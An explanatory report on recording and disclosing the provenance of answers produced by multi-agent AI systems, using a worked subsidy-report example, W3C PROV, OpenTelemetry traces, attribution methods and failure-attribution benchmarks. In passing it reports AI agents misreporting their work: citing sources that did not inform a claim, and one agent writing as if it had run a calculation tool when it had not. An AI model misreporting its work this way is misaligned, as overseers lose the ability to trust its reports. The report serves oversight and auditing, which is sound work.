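# Recording and Disclosing How Many AI Agents Produced an Answer

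## What is the provenance of an answer made by many agents?

The provenance of an answer is an account of which sources went into it, what work turned them into text, and who or what did that work. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such accounts. Its worked examples concern things like datasets, newspaper charts and blog posts. Answers from AI systems now need such accounts too, because half a dozen programs, possibly run by different companies, may contribute to a single reply, and readers can't tell this from the finished text.

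An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing steps and using tools such as web search until it reaches a goal. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical arrangement. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Complex questions may take more than ten subagents. The lead agent combines the results into a report, and a separate agent adds citations. A handoff is the passing of a task, message or result from one agent to another. The agent chain is all the agents, models, tools and operators that contributed to the answer, in the order they contributed.

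### A report on a subsidy

Suppose a homeowner asks an AI system for a report on a home-energy subsidy. The lead agent splits the question into eligibility, amounts, deadlines and approved installers, and gives each part to a different search agent. A fifth subagent writes the report from the four sets of notes, and a sixth checks the citations. The homeowner receives a report with 30 claims, 29 of which are right.

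Claim 12 is that the grant pays up to $5,000, but this year's maximum is $3,500. Search agent 2, which was researching the amounts, opened a page of 2024 rates on the subsidy office's site and noted the old figure as current. The writer copied the figure from that note. The checker found "$5,000" on the cited page and passed the claim.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace an error to the agent that introduced it by checking each agent's output only against that agent's own inputs. By that test, the error in claim 12 began with search agent 2, whose note does not match the page, rather than with the writer, whose sentence matches the note. They ran the method on 20 research tasks in each of three open-source systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 62% of the sampled sentences in the searchers' multi-document summaries contained a mistake (a missing citation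 counts as one). Yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the lead agent, presumably because much of what the searchers write never reaches those reports. Claim 12 is therefore the less common kind of error, at least in that system, and it began at the step furthest from anything the homeowner can see. The figures are approximate because a language model did the judging, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

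Handoffs also remove the signs of how well founded a claim is. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that claims changed meaning and picked up unsupported details as agents passed them through five-stage pipelines. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested twelve models and found that some treat a relayed report as first-hand testimony. Similarly, the writer in the subsidy case has seen only a note about a page, but it states the figure without qualification, as if it had read the page itself.

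### The W3C vocabulary

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a provenance model with three classes. An entity can be an object, a file or an idea, as long as some aspect of it stays fixed, so a web page, a note and a single claim all qualify. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions.

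PROV uses "agent" more broadly than AI does. Search agent 2 is an agent in both senses, while the company that operates it and the homeowner are agents only in PROV's sense. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by making the AI agent a subclass of the PROV agent. It treats each call to a model as an activity, and the prompt and response as entities.

Seven relations make up the core of the standard. Their names are in the past tense because they describe only what has already happened.

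| Relation | What it records | In the subsidy report |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to draw on an entity | Search 2 used the 2024 rates page |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | Note 2 wasGeneratedBy search 2 |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced | Writing wasInformedBy search 2 |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came from transforming or building on another | Claim 12 wasDerivedFrom note 2 |
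| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | Search 2 wasAssociatedWith search agent 2 |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | Note 2 wasAttributedTo search agent 2 |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent worked for another, which keeps some responsibility | Search agent 2 actedOnBehalfOf the lead agent |

The arrows in a PROV drawing point from later things to earlier ones, the same direction in which someone investigating an answer would work. The final report came from the checking step, which used the draft. The draft came from the writing step, which used four notes. Note 2 came from search 2, which used the 2024 rates page. A second path traces responsibility from search agent 2 to the lead agent, and then to the company that operates them both.

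W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a plain-language companion, has a similar example. Betty, a blogger, sees what looks like a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She traces the provenance back through the drawing of the chart and the grouping of the data by region, finds nothing wrong in either, and discovers that the error is in the source, a government dataset that lacks the figures for one zip code. The homeowner who traced claim 12 back would reach a page that is correct for 2024 and see no break in the path, because PROV puts the same wasDerivedFrom link between page and note whether the agent read the page well or badly.

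The primer treats a web page that changes over time as one entity and each version of it as another. If the subsidy office overwrites its rates page next month, a record that points to the page rather than to the version search agent 2 used will lead the homeowner to a different figure.

### What happened, what influenced the answer, what supports it

Under PROV, a result does not necessarily derive from everything used in making it. If a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painter has used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the writer received all four notes, but that does not establish that claim 12 derives from note 1. W3C does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place. This gap is large for AI agents, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, fills it by distinguishing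 three things that people often confuse.

It is easiest to know what happened, because the software that runs the agents can log events, such as search agent 2 fetching a certain page or the writer receiving four notes. The trace is the raw chronological record of these events. Execution provenance is a graph built from the trace, whose links show what used, produced or caused what.

Note 2 influenced claim 12 if the writer would not have made the claim without the note. Even a detailed log records only what happened, so this kind of link is usually inferred afterwards. The exception is a step that the software itself starts in response to an event, such as a retry after an error. One way to test for influence is to delete note 2, run the writer again and check whether claim 12 still appears. A single rerun doesn't settle much, because agents behave differently from run to run even on identical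 prompts, as Anthropic found when debugging its own agents.

For a single model there is a more exact measure. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask how far the probability of a response R falls when some of the sentences in the model's context C are missing, given the question Q:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without those sentences, Q)

If removing sentences makes the original response much less probable, those sentences mattered. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the method removes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a simple linear model that gives each sentence a weight. In one example, 32 removals were enough to score 98 sentences. The method would have to be run more than once for a chain of agents. It should pick out note 2 when run on the writer and the line on the rates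 page when run on search agent 2.

Evidence support is a relation between a claim and a source whose content justifies the claim. A third party can judge it by reading the two together, without knowing whether any agent opened the source. Wang and colleagues say that a source supports a claim if, taking the source as given, the claim becomes credible enough to pass a threshold set in advance. In the subsidy case, the verdict depends on that threshold. Last period's rate is some evidence about this period's, so a lenient judge might accept claim 12, as the checker did. A judge who asks whether the page establishes the *current* maximum will reject it.

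So the 2024 page was the whole reason for claim 12, but it didn't support the claim. A method that looks only for supporting sources might find none for claim 12, while one that looks for causes would find the misread line, which someone needs to see to correct the error. The 2024 page and the current rates page don't contradict each other, since their figures are for different years. Only claim 12 conflicts with the current page, because it leaves out the year.

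Conversely, a citation can support a claim but misstate where it came from. Suppose claim 7, on the application deadline, is correct, and the writer took it from a news story in note 3. The checker then attaches the subsidy office's own page, which the writer never saw. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how readily a model cites like this. They had it answer questions from five passages with a citation on each sentence, copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran it again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the citations moved to the altered passage, though the originally cited one was still there; on a set based on other web pages, about 3% did. In one run, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker, but switched its citation from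 the actor's biography to the plot of a cartoon. The models tested had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than those in commercial research products, so the rates may not carry over. But whatever the model's size, a citation is a self-reported link, the agent's own statement that a source backs a claim. It does not establish that the source influenced the claim or supports it.

Wang and colleagues show that many different runs can share the same map of claims and supporting evidence. If a single agent had done all the searching, writing and checking from the same pages, the homeowner's list of sources could have been identical. Even flawless citations therefore cannot show how many agents produced an answer or how they were arranged. A complete log of all seven agents, meanwhile, does not establish whether claim 12 is true. PROV on its own cannot help with this, because none of its relations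 compares the content of two things, so the survey has to add "support" and "contradict".

### Two neighbouring kinds of record

Provenance in this sense differs from the marks that identify a picture or a text as AI-made. A watermark or signed label applies to the finished item and mainly shows that a machine helped make it. Some signed labels also include an edit history, which makes them more like PROV. The subsidy report could carry the same mark even if one agent had written it, or if claim 12 were right.

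Records of training data cover the period before a run. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) builds a graph of how datasets used in the later stages of model training descend from one another. That graph is the same for every answer the model gives, whereas the provenance of the subsidy report is specific to one run. The term "contributive" can cause confusion here. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) reserves it for training sources and considers what a model trained without a given document would have answered, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it for material in the prompt. If the writer had produced "$5,000" from memory rather than from a page or note, the record of the run would show a claim without a source, and any explanation would have to come from the training data.

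### Who wants the record

The homeowner wants to know whether to count on $5,000. Only a small part of the record is useful for that: the source page for claim 12, the page's date, and some sign of whether anyone checked the claim against the page. The number of agents matters to the homeowner mainly as a hint of how many chances there were to introduce an error into the figure.

A developer asks which step failed and whether it will fail again. At Anthropic, users complained that agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or broken tools were to blame until they added full tracing. Souza and colleagues list the queries that a provenance graph should answer, including where erroneous data originated, which agents it spread through, and which later outputs a given agent affected. The last query matters if search agent 2's note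 also went into other people's reports. *LMLineage* (2026) frames the operator's question at the sentence level, as which input sentences caused which output sentences. How detailed a record needs to be depends a good deal on which of these questions someone is asking.

An auditor wants to know whether the process met its requirements, and may have no interest in claim 12 itself. The auditor checks whether every claim received a citation check, using the model and sources the operator had promised. Auditors usually read a trace that somebody else produced, so they also need a reason to believe it.

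The hardest questions would come up in court. Suppose the homeowner signs a contract for a heat pump relying on claim 12, receives $3,500 and sues. The court would want to know who is responsible for the error and whether the loss would have occurred without it. PROV can express that search agent 2 acted for the lead agent and the lead agent for a company. Under its definition of delegation, the party at the top keeps some responsibility, but the standard has no way to express how much. A log can show that a subagent sent a message but, as Wang and colleagues point out, not that the outcome would have been different without it. Anyone who claims that search agent 2 caused the loss is therefore making an inference, and will need reruns or expert judgement to support it.

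## What do today's agent systems record, and what do they show the user?

The developer, the auditor and the court would all start from a trace, so much of what they can learn depends on what the software running the agents records in it. Often it records only which agent called which, with what model and for how long. The person who reads the answer, by contrast, sees a finished text with sources and little sign of how many agents worked on it.

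### How software records a run

Raw agent logs have no standard format, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. The closest thing to a standard comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software and now has conventions for generative AI. It records each operation as a span, which is timed and includes the identifier of the span that started it, so the spans of a run form a tree. In the coding assistant example from OpenTelemetry's developer walkthrough, *Inside the LLM Call*, the tree has an "invoke_agent" span at the top, a "chat" span below it for each model call, and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call.

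Part of the subsidy run might look like this (the notes on the right are explanations, not part of the trace):

```
invoke_agent lead
├─ chat large-model             plans the work
├─ invoke_agent search-2
│  ├─ chat small-model          chooses a query
│  ├─ execute_tool web_search
│  ├─ chat small-model          picks a result
│  ├─ execute_tool fetch_page   opens the 2024 rates
│  └─ chat small-model          writes note 2
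├─ invoke_agent writer
│  └─ chat large-model          writes the draft
└─ invoke_agent checker
   ├─ execute_tool fetch_page   opens the cited page
   └─ chat small-model          passes claim 12
```

Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises that the calling agent write the invoke_agent span, so that the handoff has its own entry, and that the called agent write the spans below it under its own name. If a developer forgets to name a subagent, Honeycomb displays its steps as "Unknown", and counting agents by name gives the wrong number.

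Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an invoke_agent span has fields for the agent's name, ID and version. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which would reveal an unannounced change of model. The provider field is less reliable because it holds only the software's best guess. A service that looks like one company's may pass requests on to another's models.

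OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs by default, since they are often large and may be sensitive. Search queries, the arguments an agent gives to a tool and the results it receives are also opt-in. In the subsidy run, the address of the rates page is a tool argument, the text of the page is a tool result, and note 2 is a model's output, so the $5,000 figure would not appear in a default trace. A developer could count seven agents and see that search agent 2 opened a page, but could not see which page it was or what the agent concluded from it.

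Developers who want the content can put it on the spans, an approach OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing before release. For live products with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. It has not yet documented a common format for those references. Content on the spans can exceed the size limits of monitoring tools, and the conventions allow software to truncate long messages. If that removed the line with the rates, the trace would be of little use for claim 12.

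The conventions have the status "Development" and may still change. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reported that the conventions' new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Existing tools use older versions by default, so two traces of similar runs may have different field names. The major coding assistants also export different data. According to OpenTelemetry's walkthrough, GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor produces full traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is in beta.

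### From calls to dependencies

A span tree shows which agent called which, but not which results went into which later steps. In the tree above, the writer's span and search agent 2's span both sit under the lead agent, and nothing links the draft to note 2, even though the wrong figure reached the draft through that note. That link has to be recorded as the code runs or reconstructed afterwards.

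Souza and colleagues record agents' activity as the code runs. PROV-AGENT has classes for agents, prompts, responses, tool runs and the model, with its provider and settings. If a tool run relied on a model call, a wasInformedBy link connects them. Someone can therefore trace an agent's decision back to the tool run that produced it, then to the model call, then to the exact prompt.

To capture all this, a developer puts a decorator, a one-line marker, above each function that serves as an agent's tool. Whenever the function runs, the decorator saves its inputs and outputs. The developer also sends model calls through a wrapper, a layer of code that forwards the prompt and saves the prompt, the reply and the model's details. Both the decorator and the wrapper save content by default, whereas OpenTelemetry does not.

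The records go to Flowcept, an open-source provenance system that can also monitor databases, file systems and message queues without changes to the application's code. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes one such record, for a chemistry task that took about 0.06 seconds. It lists the task's inputs, the bond energies it calculated, the start and end times, the machine and the processor load. The homeowner needs far less than this, but a developer who suspected a faulty machine would want it. The decorator and wrapper only work on code that the developer controls, so if another company's agent had searched for approved installers, the record would contain only the request and the reply.

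The PROV-AGENT demonstration involves a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part layer by layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the coming layers, and another routine scores those settings. An agent running on GPT-4o then chooses among them. Each choice informs the next, and a part can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect much of the part.

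Souza and colleagues give five sample queries, including one that retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising choice at layer 2. They used a workflow that imitates the printer's because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. Only one agent made decisions, so the demonstration involved no handoffs between AI agents. The queries about errors began with a choice already identified as wrong. The paper does not report how much the recording slowed the workflow. It makes a good case that a graph can hold these links and that people can follow them, but it is much less clear whether that would help with seven agents and an error nobody has noticed.

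When nobody has added decorators or wrappers, there may be only a chronological log. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, present a prototype that rebuilds the links from such a log. AgentTrails treats each tool call as an activity and collects the strings that identify its outputs, such as file names, web addresses and storage IDs. It then looks for those strings in later calls. An output e_j feeds a later call c_i if

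K(e_j) ∩ refs(arguments of c_i) ≠ ∅, with j < i

Here K(e_j) is the set of strings that identify the output, and refs(...) is the set of things mentioned in the later call's arguments. The condition j < i requires the output to come before the call, which also keeps loops out of the graph. In the subsidy run, the address of the 2024 rates page appears in a search result and then in the call that opens the page, so this rule would join the search result to that call.

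Other dependencies are harder to establish. The figure $5,000 appears in note 2 and again in the draft, but two texts can share a number by coincidence, so AgentTrails stores such matches as candidates. A language model then uses the draft graph and these candidates to propose edits. The software rejects any edit that refers to a missing item, makes an item depend on a later one, or breaks the graph's format. AgentTrails labels exact matches, candidates and the model's edits separately, so an investigator can give more weight to the exact matches.

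In one physics task, an agent had to calculate a frequency for an imaginary hydrogen atom. The log was a long series of calls, while the graph showed that several independent quantities fed into one constant, which fed into two energy calculations and then the final answer. This made it possible to check how the answer depended on earlier results.

AgentTrails can also line up several runs of a task, even though agents may call different tools in a different order each time. It describes each call by features such as its tool, its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original data it goes back to. It then scores the similarity of two calls a and b:

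S(a, b) = Σ w_m · s_m(a, b)

Each s_m compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w_m sum to 1. The software merges similar calls into one node and counts how many runs passed through it. In a gene-data task, the highest-scoring run took a direct path, while the next two made extra calls that led away from that path. If nine of ten reruns of the subsidy question opened the current rates page and one opened the 2024 page, that one run should stand out as a thin branch.

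The accuracy of AgentTrails' links is still unknown. Wu and colleagues annotated ten logs by hand, with 234 dependencies in all, and call the early results promising, but they give no accuracy figures. They have not tuned the weights or tested very long logs, and Huo and colleagues note that the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The method also relies on arguments and responses, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default, so it would have very little to match in a default trace.

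### How a research product produces its report

Anthropic's 2025 engineering post describes a commercial research product in unusual detail. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan could be lost. Each subagent then works in its own context and sends back a condensed result. In the post's example, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, so at least two models would contribute to a report made this way. This setup beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test.

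The number of agents can also be misleading. When Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A reader told only that three agents had researched the question might assume they had done three separate investigations. The reader would learn more from the lead agent's instructions than from the count.

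The citation agent starts only after the research is over, so it matches sources to existing sentences, which is how a citation like claim 7's can arise. Anthropic also had a language model grade reports on, among other things, whether the cited sources matched the claims. This tests whether a source supports a claim, but not whether it influenced the claim.

### What users see

Anthropic says the user receives the report with its citations, which it advertises as "easy-to-check" in the feature's launch post, *Claude takes research to new places*. According to Anthropic's help page, turning on Research also turns on extended thinking by default, a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. The engineering post describes this thinking as visible. But the subagents work in separate contexts, so the lead agent's thinking might show why it split the subsidy question into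 four parts and still contain no sign that search agent 2 had misread a page.

*How to Use Claude Deep Research for Cited, Multi-Source Reports*, a guide on the website of the software company Fast.io, describes another way to get a report from Claude, the /deep-research command. This command is separate from the Research feature on Claude.ai and seems to show the user more. During a run, the user can open a view with the number of agents in each phase, the tokens used and the time elapsed, and can look up what individual agents found. If the guide is right, Anthropic already shows the agent chain, at least to people who use typed commands.

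The French company Mistral's research mode has a progress panel that shows summaries of the searches and reasoning as it works. The finished report includes citations in the text and a list of all the sources used. The full list is useful because it can include pages that the agents read but did not cite.

The best evidence on OpenAI and Google is a survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used public information and did not test the products' behaviour. They invited the developers to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four.

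Ten of the 30 products provided detailed traces of actions and visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit, and for many business products it was unclear whether anyone could monitor a single run. The paper gives these totals without naming the products, and none of the totals covers subagents or the model each one used, so readers can't tell from them what the research modes of ChatGPT or Gemini show in late 2026. The paper does name ChatGPT Agent as one of five products with a "watch mode", which lets the user follow critical actions as they happen.

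Staufer and colleagues also checked for a more basic disclosure, whether an agent makes clear by default that it is an AI. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no public document describing any default practice. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing that they are AI, which slightly overstates the finding, because some of the 21 may disclose it without documenting it. People who open a chatbot presumably know what they are talking to, so the finding matters more for outsiders such as the subsidy office, whose website the agents visit. Six products send web requests that look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, so that a website can verify its origin.

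### The gap between record and display

The table compares two possible traces of the subsidy run with the cited report that the homeowner receives.

| Part of the run | Default OpenTelemetry trace | Trace with content switched on | Report with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and order of agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model behind each agent | Yes, if available | Yes, if available | No |
| Search queries | No | Yes | No |
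| The 2024 rates page | Only that an agent opened a page | Address and text | A link |
| Note 2 | No | Yes | No |
| The text of claim 12 | No | Yes | Yes |

The default trace records the structure of the run but none of its content, while the report includes some of the content and leaves out the structure. Anthropic's routine monitoring also leaves out content. To protect privacy, its engineers watch patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations. Note 2, where the error began, appears only in the trace with content recording switched on. The homeowner who follows the citation could catch the mistake by noticing the year on the page, but couldn't tell whether the searcher, the writer or the checker had introduced it.

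An operator that holds a full trace could show more of it, but in other cases no single company has the whole record. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page describes a chain of dependencies from model providers to agent builders to the businesses that deploy the agents, with no one clearly responsible for the whole. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every way a business will use such an agent, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A customer who asked either of them for the full agent chain would probably get only part of it.

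## How fine should the record be?

Even an operator that holds the whole trace has to decide how much detail to keep. A record's granularity is the size of the smallest thing it records. Wang and colleagues distinguish six levels of granularity, which the table applies to claim 12, the false statement that the grant pays up to $5,000.

| Level | What it records | What it can show about claim 12 | What it leaves open |
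|---|---|---|---|
| Run | One entry for the whole report | Which version of the product wrote it, and when | Which agent made the mistake |
| Step | Each agent's turn, with its input and output | That the claim first appears in search agent 2's note | Whether the note caused the writer's claim |
| Tool call | Each search or page fetch, with its result | That search agent 2 and the checker both opened the 2024 page | What either agent concluded from it |
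| Parameter | Each value an agent gives a tool, and its origin | Whether the page's address came from a search result or the model's memory | Whether the agent read the page correctly |
| Claim | Links between each claim and its sources | Whether the cited page supports the claim | Which agent introduced it |
| Word | Links between words or short passages | Which line of the page contains the figure | Whether the figure is still current |

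A finer record doesn't necessarily include everything in a coarser one. For example, a map linking each word of the finished report to its source web pages could leave out every agent that worked on it.

Records of steps and tool calls are already good for checking whether an agent took a required step. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote 133 yes-or-no questions about 20 research tasks, such as whether the agent had looked up a race calendar. A language model answered them from the full traces, and its answers matched human labels 94% to 99% of the time. On a task about Formula 1 results, this exposed an agent that wrote as if it had run a calculation tool when it hadn't. Another agent scored 97 out of 100 for following the process but still gave the wrong answer because it was wrong about which drivers to count. The subsidy report would pass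 the same kind of audit because the checker opened the cited page, looked for the figure and found it.

### The limits of a finer log

The writer's model reads its whole context at once, including its instructions and all four notes, and any part of the context may affect any sentence the model produces. A log can record what was in the context but not which parts affected claim 12, so it supports only the weak conclusion that every claim used the whole context.

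Suppose the context holds 200 items, such as passages, messages and instructions, and the answer makes 30 claims. Any claim could depend on any item, so there are 30 × 200 = 6,000 possible dependencies. If each claim depended on two items, only 60 of the 6,000 would be real, and the log would look the same whichever 60 they were. Splitting each item into 20 sentences would raise the total to 120,000 without adding any evidence about which ones are real. Wang and colleagues conclude that no level of logging can establish this kind of dependence. Establishing it requires a further test, such as removing an item and running the model again.

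They estimate that testing takes one rerun per possible link, or 6,000 reruns for this report. If each rerun produces a whole new report, it can test one item against all 30 claims. That cuts the minimum to 200 reruns, though someone has to match the claims in each new report to the old ones. Neither figure allows for claims that drop out by chance. If a claim drops out of one rerun in ten even with the full context, testing each of the 6,000 links once would produce about 600 false dependencies. Repeating every test ten times takes 60,000 reruns, or 2,000 with whole reports, and that covers only the writer.

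### Rerunning from a chosen step

A run has far fewer steps than possible dependencies, so testing steps is more practical than testing dependencies. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that goes back to one step, has the model decide again from exactly the same state, and lets the run continue to the end. The tool repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome returns.

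Redoing the lead agent's plan would often get rid of claim 12, but perhaps only because search agent 2 would also run again and might read the page properly. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where a retry still makes a statistically clear difference. In the subsidy run, that could well be the citation check, since a second check might notice the year.

Claim 12 also took two mistakes. Search agent 2 misread the page and the checker passed the result, and the error would have disappeared if either had done better. Tested one at a time, each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The tool holds some steps as they happened, has the model redo the others, and measures the probability of the bad outcome, v. If a redone step always went right, the values would be:

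v(neither held) = 0, v(search held) = 0, v(check held) = 0, v(both held) = 1

Holding the search first adds 0 to the probability, and holding it after the check adds 1. The average over the two orders is ½ for the search and also ½ for the check.

In a synthetic test with a known answer, the method scored two jointly responsible steps at 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step at about 0, against a correct total of 0.91. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on long runs by real agents. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and the method doesn't cover tools with lasting effects, such as one that issues refunds.

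### Cheaper ways to find dependencies

Removing items in groups saves many reruns. If one item out of 200 is responsible for claim 12, an investigator can remove half of them, check whether the claim still appears, and keep dividing the half that contains the responsible item. That takes about eight rounds, plus any repeats to allow for chance. The method fails if two notes both contain the $5,000 figure and fall in different halves, because the claim still appears whichever half is removed.

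ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, also removes sentences in groups. It avoids much of the variation between reruns because it never generates new text. But it adds up the sentences' effects as if they were separate, so duplicates are likely to cause trouble too. It also needs probabilities that an operator renting another company's model may not be able to get.

Data-flow tracking needs no reruns. The software labels data as it enters the system and carries the label along. Wang and colleagues describe several trackers built for security, including Fides, which labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and Agent-Sentry, which traces the values in sensitive tool calls back to their sources. Data-flow tracking suits values that agents pass on unchanged, such as the address of the rates page. Once a labelled page enters a model's context, however, the cautious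 choice is to apply the label to everything the model writes next, which produces the 6,000 links again. Another tracker, NeuroTaint, is designed to follow influence even when the wording changes, but Wang and colleagues still regard summaries, paraphrases and multi-step reasoning as hard cases for data-flow tracking in general.

### How handoffs break the trail

Matching the wording of one text against the next takes even less work, and it fails in the same cases. If note 2 gives a "maximum grant of $5,000" and the writer turns this into "households can get back as much as five thousand dollars", a search for the figure finds nothing. If the writer merges two notes into "apply by 30 September to receive up to $5,000", half of the sentence comes from note 3. Search agent 2 also left out the year, which is the most important detail in the history of claim 12. Comparing the page with the note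 would reveal that omission among dozens of others, nearly all harmless.

Agents may also replace a text entirely. Chang and Echizen (2025) point out in *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance* that this can erase all trace of earlier contributors, and that a separate log can become detached from the text. They propose putting the record into the text itself. Each agent's model is slightly biased towards a set of words that encodes which agents have contributed so far and in what order, and a decoder recovers the order by counting words.

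The experiments used two to four copies of a small Llama model, which took turns continuing a passage by Alan Turing for three to six steps. The decoder has to compare the text with every possible history, of which there are (n + 1)^T for n agents and T steps. Four agents and six steps give 15,625 histories, while seven agents and seven steps give over two million. The method also requires every operator in the chain to adjust its model's word choices. Even if it worked perfectly, it would identify the agents but not their sources, so no one could use it to find the 2024 page.

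Handoffs are harder to follow when each agent's context is private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "scope distortion" among the delegation failures that get worse under this condition. An investigator who sees what an agent sent but not what it received can't tell whether that agent changed the task or passed on one that had already changed.

### Finding the step that went wrong

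Several studies have tested how useful traces are by giving language models the logs of failed runs and asking which agent was responsible, and at which step. Early results were poor. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The best automated scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Accuracy on the step fell to almost zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

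Although all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried made many mistakes about single runs, each correctly identified the agent that failed most often across the logs from one hand-built system. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but it wouldn't help a homeowner with one wrong report.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, using 148 traces recorded with OpenTelemetry. Annotators marked 841 errors, almost six per trace, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on naming both the type of error and its location. MAST, another 2025 project, classifies why multi-agent systems fail. Wang and colleagues summarise the causes as including poor specifications, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. Claim 12 would count at least partly as weak checking.

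Newer models do much better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. These scores are well above random guessing, which finds the step about 19% of the time in short logs and 4% in long ones. The models named the right agent in 57% to 67% of the short logs and 57% to 82% of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used only about 28 long logs, so a single log would shift a score by almost four percentage points.

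Some of the remaining difficulty may be in getting models to output information they already encode. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a specialised method that finds steps more accurately than the others it compares, but all of them remain markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

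What each step's record contains also matters a great deal. Who&When logs include what agents wrote but not the instructions and context they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this omission makes at least 21% of Who&When's failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs and system details. With these, their main method found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% from outputs alone. Removing the inputs alone lowered the score to 19%. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised the 30% score only to 33%. The tests used older models than those in Zheng and colleagues' study, so the gains may differ now, but they are a strong reason to record inputs before recording at a finer level.

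The studies also define "responsible" differently. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, which for claim 12 is search agent 2's note. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake, so they would probably name the checker. *DCFA* (2026) distinguishes searching for one decisive error from searching for the start of a chain of errors, and from marking every error, as TRAIL does. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes may interact. Even with a shared definition, Chen and colleagues' annotators initially agreed at only 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

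Researchers can avoid such disagreements by planting the error themselves. *AgenTracer* (2025) inserts faults into successful runs from six multi-agent systems, and corrects steps in failed runs to see which correction makes the run succeed. The result was over 2,000 runs with the faulty step labelled, which the researchers used to train a small model to find errors. *Aegis* (2025) also induces errors in successful runs and keeps only the runs that fail as intended. Training on its data substantially improved models' scores on Who&When. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds 275 controlled runs, which cover ten types of fault and include fault-free runs on the same inputs.

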